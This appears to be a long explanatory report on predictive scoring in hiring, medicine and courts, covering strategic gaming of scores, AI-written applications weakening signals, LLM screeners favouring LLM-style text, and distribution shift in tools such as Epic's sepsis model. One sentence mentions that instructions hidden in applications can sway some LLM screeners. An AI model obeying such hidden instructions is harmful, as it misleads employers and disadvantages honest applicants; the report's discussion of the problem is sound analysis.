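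### Kidneys, hearts and questionnaires

The main example comes from organ transplants. The kidney committee of OPTN/UNOS (2008), the American organ-sharing network, asked for comments on a new score for ranking people who need a kidney. One of the score's three parts was Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), which *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines as expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without one. Suppose a 40-year-old would live another 25 years with a transplant and 12 without, while a 65-year-old would live another 10 with a transplant and 5 without. LYFT would favour the younger patient, 13 to 5.

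Wang and colleagues point out that people whose kidneys fail early would therefore have a better chance of a transplant than people who delay the failure by looking after their kidneys. They give this incentive as one reason the proposal failed. Transplant surgeons had other doubts. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues wrote that including LYFT raised many questions, starting with a lack of agreement about its proper role. Waiting time remained the main factor in the system the United States adopted in 2014, according to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*.

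LYFT might not have changed much behaviour, because few people would damage their kidneys to move up a list. Such adaptation is more realistic in heart transplants. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) explains that the American rules divide heart patients into six tiers by estimated urgency, and that an implanted pump can move a patient into a higher tier. Doctors therefore have a reason to implant the pump to raise a patient's tier, and the more often they do so, the less accurately the tier reflects urgency.

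Other scores are much easier to influence. Wang and colleagues mention that the pretrial tool COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to teach them a lesson. Defendants can easily guess which answer will help them. Borrowers open store credit cards to improve their credit scores, and job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement.

### The cost of a better score

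Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this problem mathematically in *Strategic Classification*. They start with the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. Each person can then change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximises

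f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Suppose an insurer scores CVs from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone who scores at least 70, which would be the right cutoff if nobody adapted. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, rejection is worth 0, and each extra point takes time and effort that the applicant values at 0.05. (Hardt and colleagues use 1 and −1 for the two decisions, which only changes the units.) Gaining 20 points takes effort valued at 1, so an applicant benefits from closing any gap smaller than 20 points. Everyone who starts above 50 will pass, and someone at exactly 50 has nothing to gain. If the effort per point is only 0.01, even an applicant who starts at 0 can reach 70 with effort valued at 0.70, so everyone passes and the score no longer separates applicants.

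The insurer can respond by raising the cutoff. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates this remedy with a similar example. At 0.05 per point, only people who start above 70 would find it worthwhile to reach a cutoff of 90, so the insurer again accepts almost exactly the people it wanted. But an applicant who starts at 75 now has to spend 0.75 to get a job offer she already deserved. At 0.01 per point, the remedy fails because the cutoff would have to be 170 on a scale that ends at 100.

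The remedy also assumes that everyone faces the same costs. Suppose the cutoff is 90. An applicant whose software lowers the cost of each point to 0.01 can raise a score of 20 to 90 for 0.70. Reaching the cutoff from 65 without the software would cost another applicant 1.25, so she doesn't try. The score then partly measures access to the software. Wang and colleagues argue that older tools likewise reward people who know how to manipulate them.

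Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret an unreliable alternative because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. Secrecy may be even less reliable with an LLM screener. The employer can hide its prompt, but if the model is publicly available, applicants can ask it which of two drafts is better.

### Gaming and improvement

In this model, people never become better qualified, because Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the person's original features. Real applicants also change in ways an employer would welcome. An applicant who takes a course in insurance law and adds it to her CV raises both her ability and her score, while copying phrases from the advertisement raises only her score. If she has the right experience but describes it badly, helping her explain it makes her score more accurate without changing her ability.

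AI writing tools can help applicants describe themselves either accurately or misleadingly, so their overall effect on a score isn't obvious. It depends on what employers learned from applicants' writing before the tools existed.

### Written proposals before and after ChatGPT

Economic theory can explain why an employer might care about a cover letter even for a job that involves no writing. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that a demanding action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people. A programmer who understands a project can quickly write a proposal that addresses its details, while a weaker one would need much longer and may send a standard letter instead.

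Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this theory in *Making Talk Cheap* with data from Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for short jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of $30 to $250. Each application consisted of a price and a short proposal. Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers had to choose quickly because about 60 applications could arrive within a few minutes.

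Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by having an LLM grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the task. They combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18, giving more weight to job-specific criteria and penalizing text copied from the same worker's other proposals. They also measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job to the application, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

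| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.74 percentage points | −0.01 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for well-tailored proposals, and the people who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Later, employers valued tailoring less, and it no longer predicted how the job would go. The later result comes from only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before, but that sample is large enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

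The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted who would do good work. The time workers spent on an application still predicted a five-star job about as well as it used to, but the text no longer showed how much time they had spent. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores on average. The website could rank applicants by time spent instead, but they would soon learn to leave the page open while they did something else.

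The tailoring score was an LLM's rating of an application, so these results apply directly to automated screening. An LLM screener using the same criteria would have helped employers pick better workers in 2022 but would have been little help in 2024, even if it applied the criteria equally well in both years.

Some of the change may have come from workers using LLMs to write code as well as proposals, since some weaker programmers may have started to finish jobs they would once have failed. That would weaken the link between tailoring and success even if tailored proposals still came from better programmers. Galdin and Silbert could observe results only for people who were hired, and they think this made the earlier link look weaker than it was.

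### Who gets hired without the signal

The observed changes don't show how much worker ability employers lost, because nobody recorded the ability of the applicants they turned down. Galdin and Silbert estimated this loss by fitting an economic model to the data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability and costs from the effort and price the worker chose. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so that employers saw only prices and facts such as a worker's country and reputation.

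In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price. The total loss to the market was only about 1%, because employers who hired weaker workers also paid less.

These figures describe an extreme case in which proposals carry no information. Employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so the actual change in hiring was probably smaller, if the model is otherwise right. The simulated employers also have no new source of information to replace the proposals.

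Real employers did turn to other information about applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the April 2023 launch of the AI tool on the same website, using more than five million cover letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had access. The researchers compared how letters changed after the launch for workers with and without access. They measured tailoring by counting shared keywords, giving more weight to distinctive ones.

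Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. This average includes many workers who rarely used the tool, and using it raised tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. Tailoring increased most among workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. Access also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would reply by 5.2%, but this result did not hold up in further checks.

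Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52% after the tool's launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as expected if employers couldn't tell these from letters written with it. People who wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for tailoring them. The fall was larger among experienced employers. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation on the website rose by 22%.

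Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but it may be a poor substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Relying on reputation also hurts newcomers, and 84% of the workers who applied for the coding jobs after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the website.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires, the share of jobs completed or wages. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which predicts only a 1.5% fall in hiring and mainly concerns which workers get the jobs. But if employers had started hiring much weaker workers, the share of jobs completed might have fallen, unless AI was also helping those workers do the jobs. The harm to employers is therefore less certain than the loss of information in the letters.

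### When AI help makes applications more informative

The loss isn't inevitable, according to Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. In their model, the quality of an application is a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + random noise

An employer wants to know an applicant's expertise but sees only the total of that expertise and the boost from AI. If AI boosted everyone equally, the employer could expect more of everyone and learn as much as before. AI affects how accurately the employer can judge expertise because some applicants gain more from it than others, and the effect depends mainly on whether those applicants are the experts.

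In an illustration, Cowgill and colleagues give expertise and noise a variance of 1 each and the boost from AI a variance of 2. Everyone puts in the same effort in the model, so effort doesn't affect the comparison. Without AI, an employer can predict 50% of the variation in expertise from the application. With AI, this falls to 25% if the boost is unrelated to expertise, but rises to 67% if experts gain much more than others, with a correlation of 0.71 between expertise and boost. With these values, AI improves screening only if the correlation is above about 0.44, which means that it must help experts considerably more than other people.

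Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups. Each person wrote about one field they had experience in and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to revise the pitch. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

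Pitches written with ChatGPT got slightly higher ratings and were more alike. Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4–9%, but this depends on the measure. Evaluators clearly became less certain about who was an expert. Their average squared error hardly changed, at 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, and chance could explain the difference. Half of the writers were experts, so always answering "50%" would have given an error of 0.25. The evaluators could tell experts from others slightly better than chance, but they were so overconfident that they did worse than this even without ChatGPT.

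ChatGPT made assessments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate because it helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew their field's English vocabulary and could use ChatGPT well, whereas people with neither fluent English nor experience struggled. A screener that used to mark down a good engineer for poor English might also become more accurate if she gets help with her writing. But writers always used ChatGPT on their second attempt, so some of its apparent effects may come from trying again.

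*Labor market signals* (2026) is closer to the pessimistic view. LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by people.

### Models that choose their own prose

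In all these studies, people made the hiring decisions. When an LLM reads the applications, an applicant may also gain by using the same LLM to write hers. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 real CVs written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the opening summary from each CV and had several LLMs each write a new one from the rest. They then showed each model its own summary and the original, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger.

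After adjustment for quality, the five larger models chose their own summary over the human one about 84% to 91% of the time (a gap of 67 to 82 percentage points). Smaller models showed a weaker preference for their own text, and the smallest showed none.

A model might choose its own summary because it is better written, so Xu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the CV. They also asked people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this comparison tended to choose their own text even when people preferred the original. The regression can adjust only for qualities that software can count, and each person judged just 30 pairs, but together the checks make it unlikely that better writing explains the whole gap.

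These models seem mostly to favour a style that many LLMs share, so "self-preference" may be a misleading name for the effect. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it chose DeepSeek's more often, by 39 percentage points before adjustment. DeepSeek preferred its own text to that of two other models, but by only 12 to 16 points after adjustment. Using any good LLM may therefore matter more to an applicant than using the same one as the employer.

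To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four finalists from ten CVs, a human and an AI version for each of five candidates. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so style would matter less. The advantage would also shrink if nearly everyone used an LLM, and the effect would then mainly be to penalize the few who didn't.

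Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they prompted the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they took a majority vote among the model and two small models with little preference for their own writing. The table shows the adjusted gap in percentage points.

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
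| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting worked better, but random votes would also narrow the gap. If two coin flips replaced the small models, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time, whether it chose its own text or the human text. That alone would halve the gap, from 82 to 41 points for GPT-4o. It would also halve the model's advantage over chance in picking the better candidate, so an employer who uses such a panel should check that it still recognises good applicants.

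All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result fits Chen and Xiao's finding that rewriting a CV changed LLMs' rankings far more often than it changed the rankings of word-matching formulas. Applicants could game the formulas by adding keywords, and with LLMs they may do better by changing their writing style. Instructions hidden in an application can also sway some systems, although safeguards reduce this.

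### Interviews and work samples

If written applications reveal less, employers may want to rely more on interviews. An applicant can polish a letter for as long as she likes, but she has to answer an interviewer's questions on the spot, and follow-up questions about her own work are hard to prepare for. In Hardt and colleagues' model, this means each extra point takes more effort to gain. But a candidate in a remote interview can use an AI tool on another screen, and as these tools improve, the interview becomes more like a written application.

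The trials of AI interviews compared ways of interviewing. They didn't compare candidates with and without AI help, so they don't show how much such help would weaken the results. Candidates do adapt to the interviewer in other ways. In the University of Georgia experiment, for example, they exaggerated more for AI raters.

A work sample has an advantage over an interview because the easiest way to do well on it may be to have the ability the employer wants. An insurer, for example, could give applicants a realistic claim to settle under supervision. If its staff use AI, applicants should probably have it too, since the test would otherwise measure a slightly different job. The claim then has to be too hard for the AI to settle alone. Otherwise applicants will all hand in much the same answer, and the test will sort them no better than the CV score did at 0.01 per point. If applicants complete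 the sample at home, the employer also can't tell who did the work.

Employers can also pay for evidence that applicants don't produce themselves. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for a background check or market study when the writer had used ChatGPT, and $37.27 when the writer had not. A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton expects personal recommendations to become more valuable, because people who recommend a weak candidate put their own reputation at risk. That risk remains even if AI writes the letter. But recommendations favour applicants who know someone the employer trusts, and a newcomer with the right skills may not know anyone like that.

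## What happens when people, places or model versions change

A score becomes less accurate when applicants adapt to it, but it can also fail when nobody is trying to influence it. An insurer might build a screening tool from the records of experienced car-claims handlers, then use it to screen school-leavers for jobs handling flood claims. This is distribution shift, another of Wang and colleagues' objections to predictive tools. A general-purpose LLM might seem immune because it was not built on any one employer's or hospital's cases.

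### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what a system knows about a person and y the outcome. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *INCONVENIENT*, a benchmark for models trained on unrepresentative samples, distinguish three kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of people. For example, the insurer starts to attract more school-leavers.
- Label shift is a change in p(y), the base rate. In a recession, fewer new employees leave within a year.
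- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relationship between the facts and the outcome. After the insurer replaces its claims software, long experience with the old system may no longer predict good work.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. If only the mix of people has changed, a developer can give more weight to the types of people who were scarce in the old data. If the relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes has changed, which is called concept shift, the developer can't learn the new relationship from the old data. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues report that concept shift was the main kind of shift in many real prediction tasks in an earlier benchmark, so reweighting will often be insufficient.

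### The Epic sepsis tool

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, sold hundreds of American hospitals a tool that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by outside researchers, reported 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. The tool raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

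The researchers had changed the definition of sepsis and the scores they counted as well as the hospital, so the change of hospital may not fully explain the gap. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Timing alone can produce a gap of this size. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62% of the time when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria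 for sepsis.

Comparisons that use the same definition at several hospitals are better evidence of shift. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients.

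According to Tech Brew (2021), Epic responded that hospitals needed to validate and tune the tool before using it. The company had started work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Wang and colleagues say that Epic then stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Hospitals can tune the new version on their own records.

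*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. But the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or raise many more false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

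### The Public Safety Assessment

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help decide whom to release before trial. It scores people's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and flags those at high risk of violence. The University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. The PSA should therefore be less tied to one place than a tool built on cases from a single city.

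Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that in some places that use the PSA, the base rate of violent reoffending was more than ten times lower than in its training data. Their source, The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, instead compares rates among people whom the tool flagged. In the development data, 7% of flagged people were rearrested for a violent crime while on release. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, fewer than 1% were charged with one between October 2017 and December 2018. The Appeal calls the Cook County rate more than ten times lower, but the rounded percentages show only that it was more than seven times lower.

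The flag still carried some information in Cook County, since about 1% of flagged people and 0.5% of others were rearrested for violence. But a judge who took the flag to mean a 7% risk would have detained many people whose actual risk was about 1%. More than half of the county's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended.

Detention also hides outcomes, so if judges held the most dangerous people, the rate among those released would look too low. This probably doesn't explain all the differences between places. Kentucky released a smaller share of defendants than Cook County (69% compared with 84%), yet 3% of its flagged people were arrested for new violent offences. New Jersey released 96% and reported 14% for its highest-risk category.

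Even a tool built on local data goes out of date. Text-message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as a quarter, so once a court introduces them, a tool trained on data from earlier years will overestimate the risk that people miss their court dates. Logan Koepke of the research group Upturn calls such outdated estimates "zombie predictions".

### Base rates and false alarms

A change in the base rate can make most of a tool's flags wrong even if the tool is as good as ever at telling people apart. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged. If p is the base rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

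sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and scores 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 14 |
| People without the outcome | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 140/220 = 64% | 14/112 = 12.5% |

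Epic's new sepsis tool gives similar results in practice. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the tool without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, and the tool had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Only 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, as the formula predicts.

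The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but a different mix of people usually changes them too. In the Boston data, sepsis occurred in 0.7% of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69. Based on the overall sensitivity and specificity, about 3% of flags should have been right in the younger group and 27% in the older, but the actual figures were 23% and 14%. The tool wrongly flagged less than 1% of younger patients without sepsis but 32% of older patients without it, presumably because many older patients are ill in ways that resemble sepsis. It also missed nearly two thirds of the sepsis cases in the younger group. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rates among its own patients as well as the base rate.

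### A model with no local training set

A prompted LLM has no local training sample that could become outdated, and there are good reasons to expect it to work well in new settings. Its training text covers many countries and professions, and it can read a CV or a clinical note written in an unfamiliar style. Its training may also have captured relationships that a small local sample gets wrong. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues built a benchmark to test this last possibility, with about 15,500 training sets in which some relationship is exaggerated, weakened or reversed. They have so far tested only conventional models and one pretrained on artificial tables, so it is not yet known whether an LLM's general knowledge can correct for these distortions.

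The advantage of reading words instead of codes has better support. Hospitals record diagnoses and tests in different coding systems, and a model trained on one system may not recognise another. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, took a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and applied it to the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model recognised only 16% of the Biobank's codes. They also replaced each code with its plain-English description and had an LLM turn the text into numerical features. They then trained a simple classifier on British outcomes for each model.

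At Stanford the two approaches were equally accurate. In Britain the LLM's features did significantly better on 6 of 25 prediction tasks, with no clear difference on the other 19. When the LLM could use only the codes that the Stanford model recognised, it did better on just two, so most of its advantage came from reading the whole record. Unfamiliar codes may hurt performance less than one would expect. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a model from a children's hospital did not recognise about 70% of the entries in MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. Its average AUC there was still 0.815, compared with 0.842 for models trained on the Boston records.

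The classifier that used these LLM features still had to be trained on local outcomes. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested models without such training for the task, also on the Boston records. MedJev is a small open model that gives probabilities directly instead of writing an answer. The table compares its AUC with those of Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose LLM it was developed from, and a tree-based model trained on up to 1,000 local cases.

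| Outcome | MedJev | Qwen3.5-9B | Locally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.902 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
| Stay longer than seven days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.719 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.809 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.824 |

The LLMs matched the trained model at predicting deaths but did clearly worse at predicting admissions. A plausible reason is that the signs of approaching death are similar everywhere and well documented in the medical literature, whereas admission also depends on a hospital's beds and usual practices. The trained model needed only about 100 to 200 local cases to match MedJev on admissions. The comparison also favors the LLMs, because the trained model could have used hundreds of thousands of the hospital's past cases.

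MedJev ranked the patients well but overestimated their risk of dying, predicting 31% on average when 2.6% died. On medical exam questions, its confidence had matched its accuracy to within a few percentage points. Good calibration on an exam therefore does not show that a model will be well calibrated on patients, because with patients it has to estimate how common the outcome is.

LLMs did less well in other studies. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports that prompted LLMs performed far worse than every trained model on MIMIC outcomes, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning made them worse. In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 trailed a specialised trained network by 7 points of average precision on one set of medical measurements and by 47 on another. The form of the data seems to matter. In *ClinicRealm* (2024), prompted LLMs did better on free-text notes than older language models trained for the task,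 but fully trained models were still better on structured records.

Nearly all these comparisons train and test the conventional model in the same hospital, so it faces little or no shift. They measure what an LLM loses by having no local data, but they don't test whether it would beat a conventional model trained at one hospital and used at another.

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tests how well GPT-5.6-Sol predicts how long cancer patients will live, using records from two American health systems. It compares the LLM with a conventional local model trained separately on each system's records. For lung cancer, the LLM's average error was 2.35 years in one system and 4.70 in the other. The local models' errors also roughly doubled, from 2.17 to 4.32 years, so most of the difference probably comes from the patients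 or the records. For all five cancers, the LLM was worse than the local model at ranking patients by risk in both systems.

Broad pretraining doesn't remove the effect of shift in tabular data either. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine non-LLM models pretrained on many tables, using data on credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. Models that did better on familiar data also did better after a shift, but none was systematically more robust to it. The type of shift mattered more than the choice of model.

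### Test cases that the model has already seen

Developers of older tools can set cases aside before training, so they know that the test cases are new to the model. Users of an LLM rarely know what was in its training text. If the test cases were in that text, the model may have memorized the answers, and its score would then overstate how well it does on new people.

*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined 165 datasets used to test Tabula-8B, an LLM trained on millions of tables. The model's makers had published its training data, which made it possible to check for overlap. Some of the datasets with the highest scores overlapped completely with the training data. For others, the training data contained facts that revealed the answer, such as which weekday a date fell on.

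They also compared Tabula-8B with a rule that always predicts the most common answer. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model was typically only 2.5 percentage points more accurate. On a stroke dataset, both scored 94.9%. The rule is hard to beat when outcomes are rare, as the Dutch birth predictions showed, but the comparison shows that high accuracy may reflect only the base rate.

Private records are a better test. One of the two health systems in the cancer study had never published its data, and GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well there, relative to the local models, as at the other, so memorisation probably does not explain its results. MedJev's results are less reliable because Lee and colleagues had adapted it using clinical notes from the same database as the test patients. An employer can reduce the problem by testing a screener on recent applications that have never been online.

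### When the supplier changes the model

A conventional tool stays the same until somebody retrains it. Suppliers of hosted LLMs release new versions every few months and eventually withdraw old ones, so an employer that validated its screener in January may be using a different model by the end of the year. The employer can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then misses later improvements.

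No published study appears to follow one employer or hospital through such a change. The available evidence comes from giving different models the same cases. In Gao and colleagues' name audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred white names, while later models showed no such preference or the opposite one. Roy and colleagues found that the pass mark matching a model's own shortlist ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

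The Boston results show that extra training can make a model better for one decision and worse for another. MedJev was better than Qwen3.5-9B at predicting deaths and long stays, but worse at predicting admission two hours after arrival. Its predicted risks of death were also closer to reality, with an average gap of 29 percentage points instead of 43. A hospital that switched models but kept the same cut-off would therefore flag a different number of patients.

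Overall accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose two versions of a screener each make the right decision on 900 of 1,000 applicants. If they make their mistakes on entirely different people, they reach different decisions on 200 applicants, even though both are 90% accurate.

The text given to a model also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that results on old examples poorly predict a model's later performance. Taking the examples' dates into account identified the model that later performed best more often than averaging results over all the examples did.

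### Monitoring and recalibration

When the four health systems adopted Epic's new sepsis tool, they left the old one running in the background without showing its scores to staff. Both versions scored the same patients, so the researchers could compare them. An employer could do the same with a new LLM before switching, if the supplier offers both versions for a while. The employer could also keep a private set of past applications and rerun them whenever the model changes. This would immediately show which decisions had changed, but not whether the new ones were better.

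Some monitoring methods don't need outcome data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes one that checks whether the features driving a model's predictions have changed. In tests with models trained on Californian data from 2014 and applied to other states in 2018, the state that differed most depended on what the model was predicting. A detected change is a reason to investigate, since a model can still predict accurately when applied to different people.

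With some recorded outcomes, a hospital can correct the probabilities themselves. If only the base rate has changed, the correction is exact:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

Suppose a tool was developed in a place where 20% of people had the outcome and is now used where 2% do. If it gives someone a 30% risk, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Adjusting for the lower rate multiplies those odds by (0.02/0.98)/(0.2/0.8), or 0.082, which gives odds of 0.035 and a risk of 3.4%.

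Nobody knows what base rate an LLM has implicitly assumed, so its correction has to come from local cases. Stating the local rate in the prompt might help, but the Dutch birth competition showed that an LLM doesn't always make good use of a statistic it is given. Lee and colleagues used a standard method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b.

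For deaths in hospital, 50 local cases reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 29 percentage points to about 3. With 200 cases, the gap was between 1 and 6 points across the five outcomes in the table. This is less impressive than it looks, because giving every patient the hospital's average risk would also make the gap almost zero. The corrected predictions are useful because MedJev already ranked the patients well. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't fix a poor one.

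Retuning the model on local data can also improve the ranking, but it is unclear how much retuning contributed to the new sepsis tool's results. The untuned version had an AUC of 0.86 in the Boston hospitals, which is within the range of AUCs at the four systems that had tuned it, although the two studies defined sepsis somewhat differently.

All these corrections depend on records that many organisations don't keep. Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of the PSA in Kentucky, recommends regular local recalibration but told The Appeal that many jurisdictions lack adequate data to evaluate their pretrial programmes. A busy hospital can collect 200 outcomes in days, but an insurer that hires 20 claims handlers a year would need ten years, and would still have no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

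## What happens when a score becomes a decision

Suppose an insurer has all the records it needs and has corrected its model's probabilities, so that 70% of new claims handlers with a predicted 70% risk of leaving within a year do leave. The insurer still has to decide whether to offer them a mentor, more pay or different hours, or to stop hiring people like them. An accurate risk estimate doesn't show which of these would work, or for whom. Wang and colleagues raise this gap between prediction and action as another objection to predictive tools.

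### Risk and benefit

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss an example based on a recent Austrian case. A model predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time, and caseworkers use the score to hand out a limited number of training places. Some policymakers want to give the places to people at moderate risk because they think training would be wasted on those at high risk. Others want to help those at highest risk, as a matter of fairness.

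The score isn't enough to settle this dispute. Suppose each risk group has 100 people, and the table shows how many would still be unemployed after a year.

| Risk group | Without the course | With the course, version A | With the course, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| High | 70 | 50 | 66 |

In version A, 100 places would prevent 20 cases of long-term unemployment in the high-risk group and 10 in the moderate group. In version B, they would prevent 4 in the high-risk group and 15 in the moderate group. But a perfect risk score would be 10%, 40% and 70% in both versions, because it measures only the risk without the course.

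Zezulka and Genin's earlier analysis of Swiss records suggests that version A is closer to reality. Training tended to help higher-risk workers more, although caseworkers had been less likely to give them places on the most effective programmes. Giving these workers priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising overall long-term unemployment. So the two camps were arguing over a conflict that didn't exist, and accurate risk scores would not have revealed this.

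Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to a person under each available action. The benefit of the course is then

risk without the course − risk with the course.

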